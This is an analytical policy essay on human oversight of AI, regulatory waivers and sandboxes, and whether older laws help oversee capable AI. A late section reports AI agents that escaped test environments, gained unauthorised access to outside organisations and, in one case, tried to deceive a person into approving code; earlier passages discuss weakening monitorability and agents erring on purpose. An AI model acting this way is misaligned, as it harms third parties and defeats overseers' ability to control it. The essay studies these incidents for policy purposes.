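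Across all litigants, the quarterly count in Charlotin's database fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, though later entries may raise these figures. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is due more to better software than to better checking.

Judges have missed invented cases as well. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder case in which the state's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in May 2026 and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin attributes the AI use to both the prosecutor and the judge. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

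The licence did make someone answerable. Every brief carries a lawyer's name, the opponent has every reason to look for mistakes in it, and a judge can punish the person who signed. Cigna's patients had none of these checks. They received a refusal without seeing how long the doctor had spent on it, and found out only because former employees spoke to reporters, who also obtained documents.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

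Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm. In his view, they reassure the public that someone is in control, which lets agencies adopt systems too flawed to use on their own, and they shift responsibility from the people who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

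The experiments support Green's first step for some tasks but not for all. The Swedish screening programme kept its human readers and did better than before. His claim about reassurance is harder to test, because an agency might have adopted the same flawed system without human oversight. The Cigna case can be read either way. The requirement for a doctor let the company tell customers that a medical director decided their claims, but that promise also gave customers grounds to sue.

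Oversight of individual cases can fail even when everyone does the job conscientiously. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out those rates. Green would require institutions to show, before deployment, that a system is fit for use and that the planned oversight works, which would have helped here.

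In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish focuses more on what happens after an accident. She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

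Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe fits this description fairly well. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber, which had cut its test crews from two people to one and done too little to keep operators alert. Prosecutors declined to charge the company in 2019. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had left her alone to monitor an automated system, a job people are known to do badly.

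Courts and legislators can avoid this outcome. In one Delaware case, a local lawyer filed a brief that colleagues elsewhere had sent him at the last minute, and it contained citations that AI had invented. He took responsibility, but the judge fined only the other two lawyers. The fine was $3,000, though it is unclear from the summary of Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* whether that was the total or the amount for each. Once fully in force, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and make the authorised company answer instead.

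### Designs that improve checking

Neither Green nor Elish shows that human checking is futile, and some ways of organising it work better than others.

Quick citation checks are the most promising place to start. The Free Law Project's citation tool compares references with more than 18 million in its records and flags any that it cannot find, so a clerk could check every citation in a brief in minutes. Hicks notes that the tool cannot show that a real case fails to support the argument, which takes a careful reading, or that a later court has overturned it, which takes a different database. Answers from paid specialist software also need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found errors in 17 to 33 percent of answers from leading legal research tools.

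Another approach is to make the person decide before seeing the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants disliked the most helpful designs the most, which makes voluntary adoption less likely. Sánchez notes that a persuasive explanation can raise a doctor's trust in the AI without making her any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

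Managers can also measure reviewers' vigilance. Airport security staff have long had to spot images of weapons that software inserts into X-rays of real bags. An insurer could similarly add files with refusals it knows are wrong to its reviewers' queue, and would soon learn which reviewers were reading the files. The method costs little and gives reviewers a reason to check each file.

Human reviewers can concentrate on the cases where they are most useful instead of giving every file the same sign-off. In the Swedish trial, the AI scored each scan for risk, and most scans then went to one reader while the riskiest went to two. The readers did less work overall and found more cancers.

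### When the AI is better than the person checking it

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors a set of difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent. The doctors may have gained so little from it because they dismissed its correct suggestions. Models have improved a great deal since then.

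A checker who is worse than the AI can still catch some of its mistakes, but she will also change some of its correct answers. Suppose she catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 200 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 100 | 10 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 16 | About 20 |
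| Errors after checking | 116 | About 30 |

The same person, with the same skill, nearly halves the weaker system's errors but increases the stronger system's errors by half. With these numbers, she stops being useful once the AI is right about 96 percent of the time. A law requiring her signature would have been a good rule at first but become harmful within a few years as the AI improved.

The calculation counts all errors equally, though some do far more harm than others. If her overrides mostly send a case for further tests, while the AI's errors include an occasional fatal dose, she may still be worth having at 98 percent. The calculation also assumes that the AI's errors are unintentional. An AI agent working against its operator's wishes would make errors on purpose, and a person who could halt it would be valuable even if she were worse at the task. So it is worth keeping a person's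 authority to stop a system for longer than her authority to correct its answers.

For narrow tasks, regulators have sometimes relied on testing the system instead of requiring a person to check each case. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an AI that screens for eye disease met accuracy targets set in advance for the FDA, with no specialist reviewing its results. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which has no fixed list of tasks to test.

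Checking the AI's reasoning is also getting harder. People who monitor AI agents look at what the agents do and often at the reasoning they write out as they work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), concludes that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability should not come with a loss of monitorability.

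A reviewer who reads only the AI's stated reasons is less able to judge its answer if those reasons leave out what actually produced it. She needs evidence that does not come from the AI, such as the original court record, the patient's later test results or the files an agent has changed. Few of the older rules entitle her to this evidence, because a reviewer could usually question a human subordinate.

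## Waivers, exemptions and sandboxes

When a rule no longer fits, a regulator can relax it for particular companies, for a limited time and with conditions, instead of enforcing or abolishing it.

### Four ways to relax a rule

Agencies use the terms differently, but the usual distinctions are these:

| | Who benefits | For how long | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Usually a named company | Months, often for an unusual situation | It still binds everyone else |
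| Exemption | A company, or any company that meets the conditions | Years, often renewable | It still binds everyone else |
| Sandbox | Companies that officials admit to a supervised trial | The length of the trial | Officials are supposed to learn whether to change it |
| Repeal or amendment | Everyone | Until lawmakers or officials act again | It ends or changes |

A regulator can also keep a rule in place but promise not to enforce it, as Utah did for AI prescribing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises American lenders, made such promises in "no-action letters" and ran a sandbox until 2022. It announced in early 2025 that it would bring both back, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025). A company that builds a product on such a promise risks having the next administration withdraw it.

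### What a company must show

The strictest common test is equivalent safety. NHTSA can exempt a vehicle from a federal standard if the vehicle is at least as safe as the standard would make it. This test works well for stopping distances, where officials can measure what the standard achieves, but badly for warning triangles, where they cannot. Getting an exemption can also be slow. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites General Motors, which requested one for a self-driving car in January 2018. NHTSA took 15 months to invite public comment, and GM withdrew the request in 2020 before the agency had decided.

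Under other schemes, the regulator considers only whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Suppose a rule prevents ten injuries a year, and a company offers a substitute that would prevent eight and save its customers $50 million. Under an equivalent-safety test, the regulator must refuse. If it weighs costs and benefits, it may approve. Approval can be sensible, but the two additional people injured each year may not be the customers who save money.

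Regulators normally set an end date, limit where and how the company may operate, require it to report and keep the power to revoke permission. The limits matter most at the start, when the regulator knows least, because they cap the damage if the company's evidence is wrong. Revocation is a more credible threat against some companies than others. Without its permission, Aurora could go back to sending people out with warning triangles, but a start-up whose only product depends on a waiver would have to close, so officials may hesitate to revoke it.

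### The White House request

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public which federal rules hold AI back. OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the premise that most federal rules predate modern AI and assume human-operated systems. They may assume, for example, that someone can trace a decision to a person, that a person supervises the work, or that a product stays the same after its approval. OSTP sorted the resulting barriers into five categories. The examples below come from its notice and from the replies:

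| Category | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A rule assumes a person, but an agency could apply it flexibly | A standard that requires a foot-operated brake |
| Structural incompatibility | The law leaves the agency no room | A statute that defines an "airman" as an individual, so software cannot hold a pilot's certificate |
| Lack of clarity | A rule may cover AI, but companies cannot tell how | Whether retraining a medical model requires a new FDA submission |
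| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself | Guidance that stops federal staff from using AI on their work computers |
| Organisational factors | An agency has the power to help but does not use it | Officials who do not know that they can grant waivers |

Incidental regulation falls mostly into the first three categories, while direct hindrance is AI-specific. The notice was less radical than its reputation, because it stated that realizing the benefits of AI "cannot be done through complete de-regulation" and asked how agencies could relax rules while still achieving the rules' purposes.

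In one of the 793 comments OSTP (2025) received, ICLE proposed that agencies grant more waivers and use them to collect evidence, then replace rules about human operators with rules about results. It pointed out that pilots need a medical certificate, a requirement that makes no sense for software. *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the reply from the technology lobby group TechNet, made a similar case. For example, regulators could require an automated vehicle to match or beat the safety record of human drivers instead of requiring manual steering controls.

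Some of the other requests have little to do with human operators. American lenders must give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, and ICLE argues that this discourages lenders from using models that predict better but are hard to interpret. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce also wanted the requirement relaxed. ICLE adds that such explanations do not directly advance equal treatment of similarly qualified groups. But applicants also need to know the reasons so they can correct mistakes in their files, whether a clerk or a model turned them down. Lenders may find it hard to meet this requirement with a complicated model, but it is not outdated in the way that requiring a brake pedal in a driverless car is.

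*Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, by the privacy group EPIC, rejected the premise of OSTP's request and asked OSTP to withdraw it. EPIC objected that OSTP had asked which laws hinder AI but not which new ones people need, and argued that relaxing rules punishes companies that spent money complying with them. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025), in *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, likewise called for a new request. They cite replies from the American Council on Education, which wanted to keep human oversight, and from civil rights groups worried about discrimination in housing and lending.

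EPIC goes too far in rejecting the idea that existing laws can hinder AI, since some of them require things that a driverless vehicle cannot do. Its complaint that the request for outdated rules was one-sided is stronger, because rules written for people can require too little of AI as well as too much. The braking standard, for example, doesn't cover noticing hazards, because states test human drivers separately. The request should have covered such gaps too.

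It is hard to trace what the government has done with the replies. OSTP had said it would not answer them individually. In January 2026 its director, Michael Kratsios, told a House subcommittee that his office was working with industry and the public to relieve innovators of "undue regulatory burdens". He was describing the request, but did not name a rule it had changed (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Several later changes match what respondents wanted, including NHTSA's proposal on brake pedals. But these changes may well have happened without the request. The Transportation Secretary had criticised the exemption process before the replies came in, and Aurora's first beacon waiver began 17 days before the comment deadline.

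### Utah's relief agreements

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs what state law calls a learning laboratory. A company that wants to test an AI product in a way that might break a state rule can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the office and the agency that enforces the rule. The company must show that the possible benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, but not that the product is as safe as one that follows the rule. It must also show that it has the expertise and money to run the test and a plan for monitoring the risks.

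The relief can be time to correct violations before any penalty, a smaller fine or, as in the prescribing trial, a promise not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice. The office cannot waive federal law. Each agreement limits the number and type of users and sets out the safeguards. All rules the agreement does not mention still apply. The 2024 law allowed an initial term of up to 12 months and one extension of the same length. Companies must promptly report harm to consumers, privacy breaches and unauthorised uses of data, and the office can remove a company at any time.

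The first agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers, and gave the company time to correct violations before facing penalties. The office was studying AI in mental health at the time, and in March 2025 the legislature passed a law requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricting the sale of users' health information. Sandboxes are meant to lead to general rules based on what officials learn, but the legislature acted too soon to have had much data from ElizaChat's users. The law probably drew mainly on the office's research and its talks with therapists and companies.

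### Britain's AI Growth Lab

The British government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. British regulators already had sandboxes for financial services and medical devices, but each regulator could relax rules only as far as its own powers allowed. The Growth Lab would cover the whole economy, starting with areas such as health care, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing. Companies would apply for a licence to test a product while the government temporarily suspended or modified particular regulations.

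The government consulted on whether to run the lab centrally or leave it to regulators. It ruled out relaxing some protections, including consumer rights, safety, fundamental rights and workers' rights. Companies that broke their licence terms could be fined and have their tests stopped. Ministers also wanted a quicker way to make successful changes permanent.

When the consultation closed on January 2, 2026, the lab had no participants and had granted no relief, and the government had not decided what companies would have to report. The government would need new legislation to amend rules that ministers and regulators cannot change under existing law. Utah's scheme is much smaller, but it had already produced agreements with named companies and monthly figures that outsiders could criticise.

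### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would create a federal scheme run by OSTP. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents the bill as simplifying regulation while "preserving accountability". AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's text.

A company would ask OSTP for relief from particular federal rules and describe the benefits, the foreseeable risks and its precautions. OSTP would pass the application to the responsible agencies, which would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP, which would make the final decision within the executive branch. OSTP could also file applications of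 its own and, as Kraus points out, decide its own appeals.

Relief would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The company would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours and file three routine reports during the first two-year term: 40 days after the start, 30 days after the halfway point and 30 days before the end. The routine reports would be about 12 and 10 months apart, whereas Doctronic reports to Utah every month. A company that broke its agreement would have 30 days to correct the problem before OSTP could revoke the relief.

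The bill could not waive statutes, override state law or remove consumers' existing rights to sue. It therefore could not affect New York's steering-wheel law, state medical licensing or the dockworkers' contract. It could waive the rules on warning triangles, freight train crews and brake pedals, because federal agencies wrote them. A company could apparently use it to avoid the equivalent-safety test that NHTSA applies to exemption requests.

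The bill's definitions narrow the agencies' grounds for objection. A "health and safety risk" must be "likely to cause" bodily harm, so an agency might have trouble objecting to a small chance of a fatal error. The American Prospect argues that such details favour applicants. Goodwin objects in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the White House could exempt individual businesses with little transparency. The bill requires an annual report to Congress that names each company and includes its application materials, though companies need not disclose trade secrets. Favouritism is still a risk because the same office would promote AI, file applications and hear appeals.

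The SANDBOX Act has not advanced. Kratsios told senators he was willing to work with Cruz on it, according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*. But in May 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2750* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to Cruz's own committee on the day he introduced it. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, listed only one enacted AI law, which covers non-consensual intimate images. Opponents still took the bill seriously in September, when Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* called it an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation.

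### Relief in return for data

An old rule gives a regulator something to bargain with. FMCSA had no general power to make Aurora count how often its beacons came on, but Aurora agreed to do so because it wanted an exemption from the warning-triangle rule. If FMCSA had repealed the rule instead, it would have lost that leverage.

The less it would cost a company to manage without relief from a rule, the less a regulator can ask for in return for that relief. Suppose a company spends $400,000 a year on staff to comply with the old rule. It will accept reporting duties that cost $100,000, but not ones that cost $500,000. Tesla's supervised Cybercabs needed no permit in New York City, so the city had nothing to offer in exchange for data.

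The data collected through a waiver also tend to be about the subject of the old rule. FMCSA learned about warning beacons because the rule required warning triangles. It learned much less about whether the software brakes in time, which matters more for safety. A regulator can ask for unrelated information as a condition of relief, but the further the request strays from the rule's purpose, the more the condition looks like a new regulation issued without the usual public comment.

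Companies that don't seek regulatory relief provide no information to sandboxes. This seriously limits sandboxes as a source of knowledge, because the companies that apply are probably more confident in their products than those that don't.

### Whether officials can judge the evidence

TechNet itself writes that many federal agencies lack AI expertise, and that officials who do not understand a technology tend to prohibit it or do nothing. It proposes paying specialists more and temporarily posting private-sector experts to agencies. However, some of those experts would be assessing companies they hoped to work for again.

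The objection applies less to narrow waivers. FMCSA could see the weaknesses in Aurora's beacon test using ordinary statistics, without knowledge of neural networks. An agency judging a system that reads medical records or approves loans needs much more help, and a 90-day limit would make that help harder to get. If agencies published in advance the evidence they expect from applicants, as ICLE proposes, companies would know what to test and officials would have time to learn what a good test looks like.

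### Whether applicants can supply it

In most of these schemes, the company that wants relief also produces the evidence for it. Officials can reduce this conflict of interest by requiring raw data, paying outsiders to repeat tests and punishing false reports. FMCSA, for example, required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The SANDBOX Act would add a different problem by requiring an agency that refused relief to explain how the waiver could cause harm and how likely that was, using an application the company had written.

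The James Madison Institute, which supports the bill, compares a sandbox to a clinical trial for regulations. But the bill doesn't require a control group or a plan for what to measure, which clinical trials usually have. Without a comparison, a trial with no incidents can show very little. Suppose a rule halves the risk of a serious incident, from 2 in 10,000 customers to 1 in 10,000. A company that serves 5,000 customers without the rule has a 37 percent chance of seeing no incident, compared with 61 percent under the rule. It could finish its trial without an incident and conclude that the rule was useless, even though waiving the rule had doubled its customers' risk.

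The bill would let OSTP send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could approve the changes by simple majorities without a filibuster. The list could include any rule that the director thought Congress should repeal "for any reason", so recommendations would not have to be based on trial data.

### Whether temporary relief ends

ICLE's preferred precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating passenger safety on private spacecraft until there was more experience, unless a serious incident occurred first. The agency kept its power to license launches and protect people on the ground, and passengers had to give informed consent. ICLE credits this arrangement with helping the industry grow.

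The temporary ban on passenger safety rules for space tourism was originally due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. Space tourists accept the risk in writing, unlike motorists who come over a hill towards a stopped driverless truck.

Relief can also end too abruptly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended its programmes in 2022 and restored them three years later, each time after a change of president. The National Taxpayers Union criticises the programmes for mostly approving individual cases without using what officials learned to improve the rules. Approvals could therefore lapse without the agency ever deciding whether the rule was sound.

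A long exemption is reasonable if the evidence for it is good. NHTSA is right to seek a permanent change to the brake-pedal standard instead of renewing exemptions every two years, because the revised standard can keep the same stopping distances. The SANDBOX Act favours renewal without a similar check, since OSTP would have to renew a company's relief unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. A better scheme would set a deadline for the regulator as well as the company. Before the last renewal expired, the agency would have to publish the trial data and either propose a new rule for everyone or explain why the old one should stay.

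## Does incidental regulation help or hinder the oversight of more capable AI?

A more capable AI system can do more useful work, but also more damage if it fails or someone misuses it. Older laws, such as those on taxi permits, medical licences and crews, are often the only binding ones that apply when a company deploys AI, though they do not directly address the danger from more capable systems. Some people regard these laws as an existing form of oversight, while others think they distract from overseeing the most capable models and the companies that build them.

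### The case that the rules help

People who would rely on existing law argue that it is already in force, carries penalties, and applies where the public encounters AI. They also argue that it keeps someone answerable, creates records, and slows adoption, which gives people time to learn.

A country that repealed its older rules and waited for AI-specific ones would, for now, have little to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than the technology. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to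 evaluate their models.

ICLE argues that technology-neutral laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety already cover most harms from AI, and that waiting before adding to them has "option value". Lawmakers who wait can write a better rule once they have seen what goes wrong. Suppose a rule written today has a 50 percent chance of containing a design mistake that costs $2 billion, and two years of evidence would prevent the mistake. Waiting then saves $1 billion on average. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the rule would have prevented a disaster in those two years, waiting is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost less than $100 billion. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for harms a court can put right, such as wrongly refused loans, than for harms nobody could reverse.

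ICLE also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design, train and validate models, while leaving the states' general laws alone. Unless Congress then passed its own rules, American developers would have very few laws to follow before releasing a model.

Regulating AI where it is used suits many harms, because the same model can be harmless in an advertising agency and dangerous in a pharmacy. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn against "regulatory mismatch", in which a rule does not fit the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, restricting language models may do little to stop people making biological weapons if libraries hold the same information, while controls on laboratories and suppliers would work whatever tool an attacker had used. They conclude that reforming other laws would sometimes address AI risks better.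 Models have become far more capable since the paper was written, so they may now add more to what a library offers, but the argument for controlling suppliers still holds.

Old rules can also be a poor match for AI. New York's law requires a hand on the wheel because that was how drivers kept a car on the road in 1971. Rules on use also tend to apply late. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so "enforcement waits on harm".

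A licence identifies someone to punish, but most of the older rules do not require anyone to report how an AI system performs. Regulators got that information mainly through permits and through relief from rules granted in exchange for data. Information about robots is also incomplete. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, points out that official statistics count industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers but do not record which tasks the robots took over or whether they run on general-purpose models.

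In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to take decades, as it did for electricity. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation. They also argue that people will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself on less important ones.

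Old rules give overseers more time in particular jobs, even though a model that could do those jobs is already in general use. Waymo needed more than three and a half years to get its robotaxis from a first filing for San Francisco to approval for 18 California counties. Chatbots spread much faster. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people already had the model in June 2026, shortly after its release.

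Extra time also helps only if officials use it. Liu would measure how long an institution takes, after a change becomes visible, to alter an enforceable duty, open a formal review or deliver support. Consultations and public statements would not count. By that standard, FMCSA has responded to driverless trucks for companies that use beacons, but it was already working on general rules in 2024 and has not finished them.

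### The case that they hinder

Critics first point out that the most severe risks can arise before a product reaches anyone. A company needs no licence to train a model or use it internally. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Developers can also use their models to build more capable ones, and some researchers fear that this could happen faster than people can check the work. Unlike any of the older rules covered in earlier sections, California's SB 53, an AI-specific law passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

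That is a gap, but a rule that does not address a risk does not necessarily make the risk harder to oversee. To hinder oversight, old rules would have to use up lawmakers' and officials' attention, give them false confidence or push AI into places where nobody oversees it. There is little evidence that they use up attention. California has some of the most detailed robotaxi rules in the United States and still passed SB 53. Rules may well push some AI use inside firms, where no licence applies, but nobody has measured how much.

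Critics are right that many rules protect incomes, but these rules can still help a safety regulator. The reporting duty in the freight-crew rule is one example. The bigger danger is that a rule defended as a safety measure keeps out a safer machine.

False confidence is a more serious problem. Cigna's bulk denials and the experiments on automation bias give good reason to think that a required signature can be mistaken for control when nobody is checking. A legislature that already requires a human in the loop may see less need to test the system. This is hard to prove, since nobody knows what the legislature would otherwise have done.

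No single authority sees all of a model's effects, either. If a general-purpose model had a fault that affected hiring, legal filings and medical advice, each regulator would see only a few isolated cases. Liu adds that the company controlling a model may be far from the places where its effects appear, and that institutions that deal with a single firm or sector have trouble assigning responsibility.

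Having several authorities can also help, as when California's DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. A single regulator that believed the company's account would have had nobody to correct it. Oversight suffers when agencies do not share information, or when each can refer a problem to another, as happened with San Diego's trolley tracks.

### A driverless taxi and an AI that renews prescriptions

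The two arguments fare differently depending on the system:

| | Driverless taxi in California | Prescription renewal in Utah | Agent used only inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older law that applies | Road and passenger permits | Medical and pharmacy licensing, relaxed by agreement | No permit; general law if the agent harms an outsider |
| Limit on scale | Approved areas | Patient numbers in each phase | Whatever the company decides |
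| Who can stop it | The DMV | The state AI office | Mainly the company |
| Who receives regular reports | State agencies | The state AI office | Nobody, under the older rules |

Incidental regulation is best suited to driverless taxis because the danger is physical and occurs on public roads, where police and passers-by can see it, and the state can restrict a whole fleet at once. California took Waymo off its freeways within a week after three of the company's cars drove into a closed work zone.

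But the insurance institute's figures suggest that Waymo's cars would have 32 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100, so leaving that driving to humans during the delay would mean 68 more crashes. A cautious regulator could reasonably accept this for a few months, but it would be hard to justify for years.

AI prescribing is a more mixed case. Utah's licensing law would have prevented the service, so it helped oversight mostly by giving the state something to trade for monthly figures from Doctronic and a cap on patient numbers. The critics are right to worry that human oversight could become a formality in the trial's later phases, and that authority is divided, since the medical board learned of the agreement only after it was made.

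Prescribing rules control access to a drug, but any chatbot can still tell a patient whether to keep taking it. Older rules generally work best when using AI requires a gatekeeper's permission, for example to obtain a drug, file a document in court or use a road, and are much weaker when the AI only gives advice.

If the developer improves the model, earlier test results may no longer apply. ICLE describes a possible remedy from medical device regulation. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI device can specify planned changes in advance, along with how it will test and monitor them. ICLE would have the FDA approve a maker's testing and monitoring procedures instead of one fixed version. That would suit prescribing software and would be closer to system oversight than a doctor's signature is. But it depends on officials being able to judge whether the procedures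 are good, not just well written.

### Agents that left their test environments

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its unreleased models, acting without human direction, had left an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

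Anthropic had to search 141,006 test runs to find those three incidents, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. An inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 2 percent chance of finding one, so occasional inspections would probably have missed them.

The UK AI Security Institute found a much higher rate in its own demanding test. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the institute ran one challenge 122 times and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's agent and two by OpenAI's. In the most serious case, an agent that Anthropic confirmed was its own tried to deceive a person into approving code the agent had written. The institute found no real-world harm.

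Deception of that kind makes a required signature less reliable than the medical experiments suggest. The doctors in those experiments received wrong advice, but nothing was trying to make them accept it. An approver facing a deceptive agent needs a way, independent of the agent, to confirm who is asking and what has changed.

Older law did apply once the agents reached other people's computers, though awkwardly. Most countries make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission, but the main US federal statute requires intent, and nobody at either company is known to have intended the break-ins. The victims could sue for negligence. If an intruder exposes personal data, the GDPR normally requires the organisation that held the data to notify the authorities, so the victim would have to report the breach, while the company whose agent broke in might not have to.

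Most of the argument that incidental regulation helps oversight fails for the internal agent. No permit requirement applied, no older rule slowed the tests, and the public benefited from the companies' records only because the companies chose to publish what they found. The Next Web quotes Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, saying of the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

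The incidents also count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because nobody had given the agents access to these organisations, so they had not first had to prove themselves in a role with less responsibility. A defender could fairly reply that tests exposed the problem while the damage was small. But the next company to find such an incident may keep it quiet. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have proven insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into what companies deploy internally.

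### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

AI-specific law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models not yet on the market or in service, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official reasoned that Hugging Face serves European customers, according to Taiwan's yam News. On that reading, the Act's reach would depend on the victim, and it might not apply to the same escape into the systems of an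 American company with no European customers.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to state its interpretation and says lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be that broad. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case.

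Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined this question before the incidents. The Act covers AI systems that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union", which could include a company's use of its own system. He concludes that internal deployment arguably falls within the Act unless a company develops and uses a system solely for scientific research. Research and testing before internal deployment would still fall outside it. This distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply, because a company may use a model to write code for its staff while testing the same model for dangerous abilities. The words "in the Union" also make the Act harder to apply to a company whose staff are all in California.

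The Commission may have a simpler route, because a developer whose model is covered must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including its development. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, and the exemption might not then protect OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the Commission had sent each company two requests for information and received the answers. It could open formal proceedings in December or January, but has found no breach. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

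The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on August 2, after the July incidents, so it is too early to call the Act a failure. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, was adding 38 people. But according to The Next Web, the office has had trouble getting access to some frontier models, and models are hard to test without access.

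### Export controls against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used a law written for other purposes to restrict frontier models directly. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably determine its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

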